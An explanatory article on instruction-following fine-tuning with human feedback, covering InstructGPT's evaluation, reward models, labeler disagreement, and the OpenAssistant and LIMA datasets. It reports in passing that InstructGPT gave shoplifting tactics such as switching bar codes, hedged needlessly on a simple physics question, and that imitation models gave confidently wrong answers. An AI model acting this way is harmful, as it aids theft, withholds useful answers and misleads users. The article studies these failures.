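# Human feedback fine-tuning for instruction following and its limits

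## What a language model must learn to follow instructions

Human feedback fine-tuning trains a language model, a program that produces text, to do what people ask of it. The method starts with a model that has learned only to continue whatever text it receives. People write examples of good replies and compare replies that the model produces, and developers use both to adjust the model. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained this way, the default in its commercial service. OpenAI's stated reason, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), was that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out a user's task. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the method as one part of post-training, which is all training after a model has learned to predict text.

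### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole common words and sometimes pieces of rarer ones. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token of a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) so that the token that came next in the text becomes a little more probable. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used a Google model with 137 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It was pretrained on 2.49 trillion tokens, mostly from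 web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Nothing in this procedure identifies some of the text as requests or indicates that requests call for replies.

The text that a user gives a model is the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, include among their sample prompts a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. A person reads this as a job to do. For a base model, meaning one fresh from pretraining, it is the beginning of a document, and plenty of documents could begin that way. One of them is a worksheet for a writing class, which might go on like this (the example is invented):

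> Write a short story where a penguin gets lost in a supermarket. Write a short story where two snails run a race and both lose.

As a prediction this is quite good. As a reply it is useless.

GPT-3 did much the same. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it began with another question about socks and continued in the style of a question-and-answer page. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behavior but did not select among the outputs. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes the same behavior in base models generally, which may repeat the question, invent more questions or add loosely related context.

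Larger models have the problem too. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a much later model from Meta, and Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both named George W. Bush. The base model then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar, while Tülu 3 gave Bush's dates in office and stopped.

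A user can get an answer from a base model by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. For the bear example, the prompt might be a title, an author's name and "Once upon a time". *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that even a simple template gets answers from base models consistently. The quality of those answers can depend a lot on wording, however. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 ten phrasings of a task that required it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A phrasing that GPT-3's developers had published scored 58.8%, while the other nine had a median of about 53%, close to guessing.

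### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The most direct data is a demonstration, a reply that a person writes to show what the model should produce. For the bear prompt, a labeler (someone hired to write or judge replies) might offer this:

> Bruno walked downhill until the trees ran out and the sand began. A seal lay on the only warm rock, and she moved over. They shared it until the tide came in. Then Bruno climbed back to his cave, smelling of fish.

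Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective as pretraining. It raises the probability of each token in the demonstration, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes one addition, special formatting tokens that mark where the instruction ends and the response begins. These tokens also determine which parts of the text count toward the training loss.

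Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the action is a reply. If x is the prompt and y the reply, the policy π gives the reply the probability π(y | x), the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a story of a few hundred tokens that product is vanishingly small, so the calculations use its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum:

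log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

If a reply has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, its probability is 0.05 and its log-probability is about −3. More likely replies have log-probabilities closer to zero. Most later training methods amount to different rules for deciding which replies' log-probabilities to raise, and by how much.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and in 2021 two groups found a way to avoid writing most of them. Language researchers had built many public datasets of inputs and correct outputs for tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and reading comprehension. Rephrasing the inputs as instructions turned these datasets into training examples. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets and called the resulting model FLAN. They sorted the datasets into twelve types of task and tested FLAN only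 on types left out of its training. With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

FLAN's gains came partly from the instructions themselves, not just from practice on many tasks. When Wei and colleagues trained the model without instructions, on bare inputs and outputs, its average score on four unseen types of task fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Training with only the task and dataset name before each input gave about 47. Instruction tuning added little where a task already amounted to finishing a sentence, since next-token prediction covers that case without any instruction.

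Sanh and colleagues built a similar model, T0, with 11 billion parameters and a far more varied set of prompts, collected from 36 contributors. It matched or beat GPT-3, a model about 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets from unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer on unseen tasks, and that extra templates made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues, however, saw gains at 3 billion parameters and found that more prompts per dataset helped. They suggest that T0's different pretraining or its more varied prompts might explain the discrepancy, but they did not fully test either explanation.

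FLAN's tuning took less than 2% as many steps as its pretraining. OpenAI reports that InstructGPT's fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, and concludes that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. Lambert thinks this conclusion holds for light post-training but not for the leading models of 2026, where reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the compute.

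Public datasets are limited because they tend to contain tasks whose answers a program can score. A story about a bear and a seal can't be scored this way because it has no single correct version. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, and their labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of models tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

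### What imitation leaves out

Hiring people to write thousands of example stories helps, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* why copying human text and producing good text are different goals. Supervised training does not separate important errors from trivial ones. If the demonstration has "cave" and the model favors "den", the training corrects it, though either word would do. A continuation that leaves Bruno on the beach for good fails to follow the request, but the training objective does not mark that as a worse mistake. The model also learns to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. When the model is used, it continues its own text, which can drift away from anything in the examples.

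In reinforcement learning, the policy samples a reply, something scores it, and the training program changes the parameters so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Suppose the policy writes four bear stories and they score 2, 5, 1 and 4. The average is 3, so a simple version of the method raises the log-probabilities of the second and fourth stories and lowers those of the others. Then the policy samples again. Nobody has to write the ideal story, because the policy can find better ones by sampling. Lambert also points out that supervised fine-tuning works token by token, while reinforcement learning scores the whole response and can show the model what to avoid.

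Scores from 1 to 10 are hard to collect consistently because two labelers may mean different things by a 7, and one labeler's standard may shift during the day. Labelers don't need a shared scale to compare two replies. Suppose that in one reply to the bear prompt, which is beautifully written, the bear decides to live with the seal, and in a second, plainer reply, he goes home. A labeler can choose the second for following the request without deciding how many points good prose is worth, and without being able to write either story. This judgment that one reply to a prompt is better than another is called a preference comparison.

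### Learning a score from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how to train on such judgments at scale, though on video games and simulated robots rather than text. Reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than people can watch. So the researchers trained a second network, a reward model, to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer, and let that network do the scoring. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards it predicts for clips A and B, then

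P(person prefers A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses the difference between two responses' rewards to calculate the probability that a person will prefer one to the other. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The model works much like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

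The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair. On eight simulated robot tasks, the system did nearly as well with 700 judgments as with the true reward. Results on Atari games, with 5,500 judgments per game, were more mixed. The system trained on human feedback did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour. People can easily recognize a backflip, even though it is hard to demonstrate one in such a body or write a formula that rewards it.

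Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people gave them much more consistently than scores, though they reported no figure for the difference. In a separate test, they replaced the human judge with a program, so that every score was exact. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither format was consistently better on Atari. Part of the advantage therefore comes from the mathematics of fitting a reward rather than from human consistency.

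In the same experiments, the reward model captured only part of the goal when all the comparisons came from the start of training. One agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this.

Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text by training a model to summarize Reddit posts. They started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries and collected comparisons, of which they released 64,832. They then trained a reward model and used it to train the policy, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written originals 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had only supervised training. Some of the gain came from the new summaries being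 longer, and correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five percentage points.

Comparing outputs is easier than grading them, but people still disagree about which is better. In this project, labelers made the same choice as the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Reaching this level of agreement required detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. An earlier project produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought were fairly poor.

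### One reply at a time

In all of this work on text, people judge a single reply to a single prompt, which is single-turn use. In multi-turn use, the user answers the reply and the model replies again, with the conversation so far serving as the prompt for each new reply. The InstructGPT training was strictly single-turn. Each episode ended after the policy received a prompt, produced one response and got one score, even if the prompt contained earlier dialogue.

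This matters most when a request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information needed to satisfy it. The bear prompt gives little beyond a plot. It leaves open whether the story is for a four-year-old or a magazine, how long it should be, and whether the seal can talk. Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to infer as best they could what the user wanted, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. But the labelers usually hadn't written the prompts themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that their guesses could differ from what the user meant. A good human writer might ask how old the child is before starting. In single-turn training, a labeler would have to rate that question as a finished reply, without seeing the user's answer or the resulting story.

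## What the InstructGPT evaluation measured

OpenAI trained InstructGPT much as Stiennon and colleagues had trained their summarizer. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, fitted a reward model to labelers' comparisons and then applied reinforcement learning, a method that researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It judged the result mainly by asking people which replies they preferred. For the tests published in March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts from customers who had contributed no training data, generated replies with several models and had labelers compare them. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which labelers preferred its reply to a fixed baseline's. The baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on demonstrations, performed near the middle of the group. Labelers also rated each reply from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no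 questions about it, such as whether it made up facts.

Labelers preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so on these customers' requests, the training helped more than making the model a hundred times larger. At equal size, InstructGPT won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3. It still won 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a prefix with worked examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. Two researchers spent an hour each writing candidate prompts, and the team used the one that earned the highest score from the reward model. InstructGPT beat versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets 78% and 79% of the time.

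The test prompts came from people using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The judges may also have been biased, because they came from the same team of about 40 contractors who had produced the training data. OpenAI therefore hired a second group, who had labeled none of that data, and they favored InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate.

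### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarizing an article, call for a reply that uses only information in the prompt. On these closed-domain tasks, GPT-3 made things up in 41% of its replies and InstructGPT in 21%. Gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse on it than a GPT-3 of the same size. Two of the test's creators pointed out to OpenAI that the automatic scoring had overstated the improvement, so the main results rely on human ratings.

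The researchers measured toxicity by having the models finish sentences and scoring the results with software that gives more toxic text a higher score. When told to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT model averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 averaged 0.233. Without that instruction, their scores were nearly the same, at 0.234 and 0.231. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at following both instructions.

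The bias tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". An unbiased model would assign both the same probability, which gives the maximum score of 1. On one such test, Winogender, InstructGPT scored 0.737 and GPT-3 0.735. An instruction to be respectful raised GPT-3's score to 0.796 but lowered InstructGPT's to 0.696. The score measures only how strongly a model favors one sentence, and InstructGPT seemed to favor one more strongly whether or not it fit a stereotype.

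### Losses on public benchmarks

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some things GPT-3 could already do. These are scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Reinforcement learning, no pretraining mix | InstructGPT, with pretraining mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
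| DROP (reading and reasoning with numbers) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (picking a sensible continuation) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax, and worried that a high tax would lead people to choose more capable but less aligned models. The reward depended only on how well a reply suited a customer's prompt, so the policy could lose other skills without losing reward. To counter this, the researchers also trained the model during each reinforcement learning update to predict the next token of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, using eight pretraining examples for every scored reply. This doubled the training time.

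Strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages the policy's probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, would have been simpler than mixing in pretraining data. But on the smallest model, even a hundredfold increase did not repair the losses, and it sharply reduced the reward. The pretraining mix recovered most of the loss in reading comprehension and translation but little of it on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, the gap on DROP shrank to about two points. Labelers' preferences hardly changed when the researchers added the mix, so they could not have detected the losses from the win rate alone.

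### What a label stands for

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for two people choosing at random between two replies. The second group of labelers agreed slightly more often, 77% of the time, although they had not gone through OpenAI's screening test.

Very different situations could produce 73% agreement. Suppose every pair of replies has a truly better one, and each labeler independently picks it 84% of the time. Two labelers then agree on 73% of pairs. Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes, that everyone agrees on 45% of pairs, and that people's tastes split evenly on the rest. Agreement is again about 73%. More labels would help in the first case, but in the second the disputed pairs have no single right answer. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so its data could seldom show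 which pairs were contested.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular labelers. They split the labelers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups in training. The small drop suggests that the model had learned preferences these people shared. But the labelers had all been screened on how often they ranked replies as OpenAI's researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75%. A bias that nearly all raters share, such as a liking for agreeable answers, would not lower either accuracy figure.

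Labelers also had to guess what customers wanted without meeting them or seeing where the reply would be used. They marked about 8% of the prompts in the reward model's training data as ambiguous. They skipped the least clear prompts, which removed some of the requests they were most likely to misjudge. OpenAI instructed them not to assume, for example, that "football" means the American game. In borderline cases, they were to consider which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant, so they sometimes relied on their own taste where the prompt was unclear.

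*Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) argues that questions lacking context, such as "Is coffee good for you?", can lead evaluators to judge answers arbitrarily. A good answer for a pregnant woman may be a poor one for a student before an exam. The paper proposes giving evaluators invented follow-up questions and answers that supply this context.

Outsiders can misjudge how a user felt about a conversation even after reading all of it. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers chat with a model and rate the experience. Three other people then rated 96 of the 314 conversations as if they had been the user. One worker rated a conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. Users tended to like conversations in which they felt the model wrote like them, but the outsiders' ratings of that similarity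 showed no clear relation to the users' own. The outsiders also agreed poorly with one another, perhaps because each judged about 20 messages at once.

OpenAI also evaluated InstructGPT by a different standard from the one used in training. It told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but told them for the final evaluation that truthfulness and harmlessness usually mattered more. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT suggested using quiet corners, taking small items and switching bar codes. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. They left refusals to later work, partly because the acceptable level of risk differs between applications.

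The instructions may have caused smaller faults too. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict it accurately. The researchers suspected that labelers rewarded hedging because their instructions favored humility.

### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that they had aligned the model with the preferences of particular groups, not with human values in general. One group was their labelers, who were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The researchers also shaped the model by writing the labeling instructions and settling hard cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, because the training used their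 prompts. Most of these customers had come through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, and what a customer wanted might not be good for the people using the customer's product. The researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, they suggested giving that group's judgments more weight.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, rate replies to their own prompts, so the labelers were also the users. The rankings of the 21 models depended on who was rating them. Mistral 7B, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, while Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among those in the United States. Random groups of 100 people also produced noticeably different rankings, so some of this variation is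 probably due to chance. In the US sample, the most popular model was a person's first choice 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The researchers had asked for two thirds of the conversations to be about values or controversies, so PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree about everyday requests.

The choice of raters affected everyone else. In one simulation, Kirk and colleagues let 100 white Americans choose a model for the whole US sample. Average satisfaction tended to be higher than when 100 representative Americans chose, but nonwhite participants were worse off.

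Recruiting a wider range of people does not help if none of the replies offered is what they want. A grieving person who would like religious comfort, for example, can't choose it from four secular condolences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four replies to everyday prompts, including some that the researchers had picked to express contrasting values. People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all the English replies from 21 models leaned toward secular values and self-expression. The models' replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four replies to a prompt in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained any that favored traditional values. Asking a single model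 to write four replies representing diverse values raised that share to 60%. InstructGPT's labelers also ranked replies that OpenAI's own models produced.

### Noise and real differences

One way to detect noise is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one reply much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other more often than these people agreed with themselves, though the tasks were different and the 2026 study had only 75 repeated comparisons.

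In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar instability in PRISM. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Such ratings don't measure values, since people have little to prefer in a greeting. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers think the answer may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. On this view, people sometimes form a preference only when asked, and it depends on what they happen to notice.

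Averaging removes noise only if the errors cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues also studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, and found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may not be better, because inconsistent raters may also be more permissive, and removing them would then discard their opinions along with their mistakes.

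Other disagreements are stable enough to have identifiable causes. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the material, the task or the raters, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and found that length played a part in about 40% of the disputes and an unclear task in about 20%. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% of disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other. Much of this disagreement is about taste rather than values. In one pair, for example, raters chose between a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply about whether to give a gold or silver necklace. Disputes over safety and refusals,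 where moral values are more likely to matter, were common in only one of the datasets.

A comparison can also create disagreement by forcing people to choose between two replies when they would accept both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three replies as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies, so picking one winner would discard another acceptable reply. For instance, Malaysia's year of independence can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. But participants accepted 65% of all replies, and accepting replies at random at that rate would have produced the same pattern on about 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore reflects how readily people accepted replies, and the evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints has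 to come from the reasons they wrote down.

A standard reward model doesn't preserve these distinctions. If it gives one reply a 73% chance of winning, everyone may lean slightly toward that reply, or 73% of people may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly prefer the other. The reward models tested in *Diverging Preferences* favored one reply about as decisively when raters were split as when they agreed, even after training on every rater's label instead of the majority's. *Diverging Preferences* then trained a model to predict a range of rewards for each reply. This model was better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

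## How much human-written data OpenAssistant and LIMA needed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its customers' prompts and its contractors' labels, and kept both private. Two later projects tried to do without this data, using very different amounts of human writing. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) released 161,443 messages, about 95% of them written by volunteers. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples, with no preference comparisons, and people often liked the model's replies as much as those of commercial systems.

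### Volunteers and conversation trees

An OpenAssistant conversation is a tree that starts from one prompt. Volunteers write alternative replies as the assistant, and another volunteer answers each reply as the user. This continues until the tree reaches a set size, which is nine messages under the published settings. Any path down from the first prompt reads as an ordinary conversation.

More than 13,500 people contributed to OpenAssistant through a website that gave them one small task at a time: write a prompt, reply in either role, label a message or rank replies. Successive messages in a conversation could therefore come from different people. Writing prompts was so popular that a lottery decided which ones would be extended into conversations. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 are single prompts that the lottery had not yet selected, and only 10,968 are complete. The messages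 cover 35 languages, but most are in English or Spanish.

Under the published settings, three people checked each reply for spam, rule-breaking and quality, and three people ranked each set of competing replies. A voting method combined the rankings by accepting the strongest majorities first and skipping any that contradicted those already accepted. Contributors earned points when others rated their work highly. Moderators watched a "Trollboard" of those who attracted the most complaints and banned people who pasted in answers from ChatGPT. These checks could not make the contributors representative. About 89% were male, their median age was 26, and a small number of enthusiasts wrote a large share of the data.

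Under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. For the bear story, one volunteer could ask how old the child is, a second could answer, and a third could write the story. But the rankers, like InstructGPT's labelers, had to judge the question before seeing what it led to.

Kilcher and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on the data. Falcon 40B's average score on seven standard language tests rose from 72.3 to 74.0, while the smaller Pythia 12B's stayed at 60.3. One Falcon version beat ChatGPT in a ranking judged by language models. On programming problems, however, ChatGPT solved 72% and the best OpenAssistant model solved 20%.

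Adding reinforcement learning raised a LLaMA model's place in the same ranking but lowered its programming score from 20% to 15%. Kilcher and colleagues suspected that the cause was their reward model, which was trained on rankings of messages written by people, whereas InstructGPT's was trained on rankings of a model's replies. Volunteers' messages probably contain few of the mistakes that a policy makes, so the reward model had few examples from which to learn to penalize them.

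### A thousand chosen examples

LIMA tested what Zhou and colleagues call the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

LIMA took 400 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction. Its researchers wrote 200 more themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Stack Exchange answers had to have at least 10 net votes, fall within a set length range and avoid the first person. All the replies were meant to sound like the same helpful assistant, while the prompts varied widely.

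LIMA used only a thousand training examples, but a lot of human work went into making them available. WikiHow alone had more than 240,000 moderated articles to choose from. Stack Exchange votes, which are a kind of preference, also helped select the data, although LIMA's training used no preference comparisons.

LIMA's base model was Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters. Crowd workers compared LIMA's replies with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's reply on the other 57% of prompts. The researchers had written 230 of the test prompts themselves. Different people wrote the training and test prompts, but the two groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions.

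The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's replies on their own merits and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable and 6 failures. LIMA was weaker on safety, for which it had only 13 training examples. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

To find out what made the small dataset work, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different selections and had ChatGPT grade the results from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average score by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow's uniform "how to" prompts. Increasing the number of examples as much as 16-fold did not help. But six extra examples greatly improved LIMA's responses to requests for a particular structure, such as a summary in bullet points, which early versions had handled poorly.

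### Instructions from models

Other researchers had a model write the examples. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks written by people. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, asked for new ones, and then had it produce inputs and answers. After discarding near-duplicates and obviously faulty text, they had about 52,000 instructions. An expert checked a sample of 200 examples and found that only 54% were entirely valid.

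Training GPT-3 on this flawed material still raised its score on unseen language tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. This strongly supports the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing abilities, because GPT-3 can hardly have learned new facts from its own output. On a separate set of 252 practical requests, the gains nearly stopped after 16,000 instructions. Replacing GPT-3's answers in the training data with those of a better model raised performance by another 10%, so data quality still mattered past that point.

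In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used a similar procedure but had text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples, for under $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them cost less than $100. In a blind comparison on single-turn requests, five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. Alpaca wrongly named Dar es Salaam, rather than Dodoma, as the capital of Tanzania, in an answer as fluent as a correct one.

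*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examines that kind of mistake. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's replies as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did not improve on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, and sometimes got worse. On questions about facts in Wikipedia, the largest model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

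The imitation models had copied ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%, almost the same as a second reply from ChatGPT. Confident, well-organized answers can persuade raters who don't check the facts, which is also a reason for caution about the preference figures for Alpaca and LIMA.

Imitation could still improve a narrow skill. Training on about 6,000 synthetic examples of Wikipedia-style questions and answers raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning.

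### Later evidence on quantity

The amount of data supervised fine-tuning needs depends on the skill. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) finds that fewer than 1,000 well-chosen examples are often enough to bring out reasoning, that ten have worked in extreme cases, and that adding more can do harm. But in *SWE-Master* (2026), which trained a model to fix software over roughly a hundred steps, the share of problems solved rose steadily from 6.2% with no examples to 57.8% with 60,000, leveling off only after about 48,000. Pretraining text probably contains many worked solutions to math problems but few complete records of an agent using tools, which may explain the difference.

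Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, make it measurable. If T is a task, δ a target score and θ the parameters of a model, they define the task's remaining complexity as

C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

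The program might contain compressed training examples, parameter changes or a prompt, so the definition allows all these ways of adapting a model to be compared on one scale. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, the researchers reached strong performance with programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained took megabytes or even gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. The model therefore had the abilities before post-training, but making some of them accessible took much more information than choosing a format would.

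Style can also affect whether an answer is right. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that much of what a model gains from alignment is a habit of answering step by step, and that this habit makes its answers correct more often.

The best examples seem to be those that suit the particular base model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 1,000 models in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* and found that perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model, often predicted the gains better than the similarity between the training data and the test did. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) collects several answers to each instruction and keeps the one closest to what the base model would write.

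People may now contribute more by writing requests than by writing answers. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) paired human-written instructions with model-written answers, which worked better than data written entirely by models. In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), the version tuned on human-created data did worse on some benchmarks than the project's other instruction model, though the comparison did not isolate the effect of the data's source.

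### From single replies to conversation

All of LIMA's 1,000 examples were single-turn. Zhou and colleagues chatted with the model ten times and graded every reply to see whether it could still hold a conversation. It could refer back to earlier messages, but in six of the ten conversations it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. For example, when asked to turn an answer about time travel into a fictional essay, it began by repeating the answer almost word for word.

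The researchers then gathered 30 dialogues, writing 10 themselves and editing 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They fine-tuned the base model again on all 1,030 examples and held 10 new conversations with the resulting model, using the same opening prompts.

| | 1,000 single-turn examples | With 30 dialogues added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 10 | 10 |
| Replies graded | 42 | 46 |
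| Excellent | 19 (45.2%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Acceptable | 8 | 10 |
| Failed | 15 | 1 |

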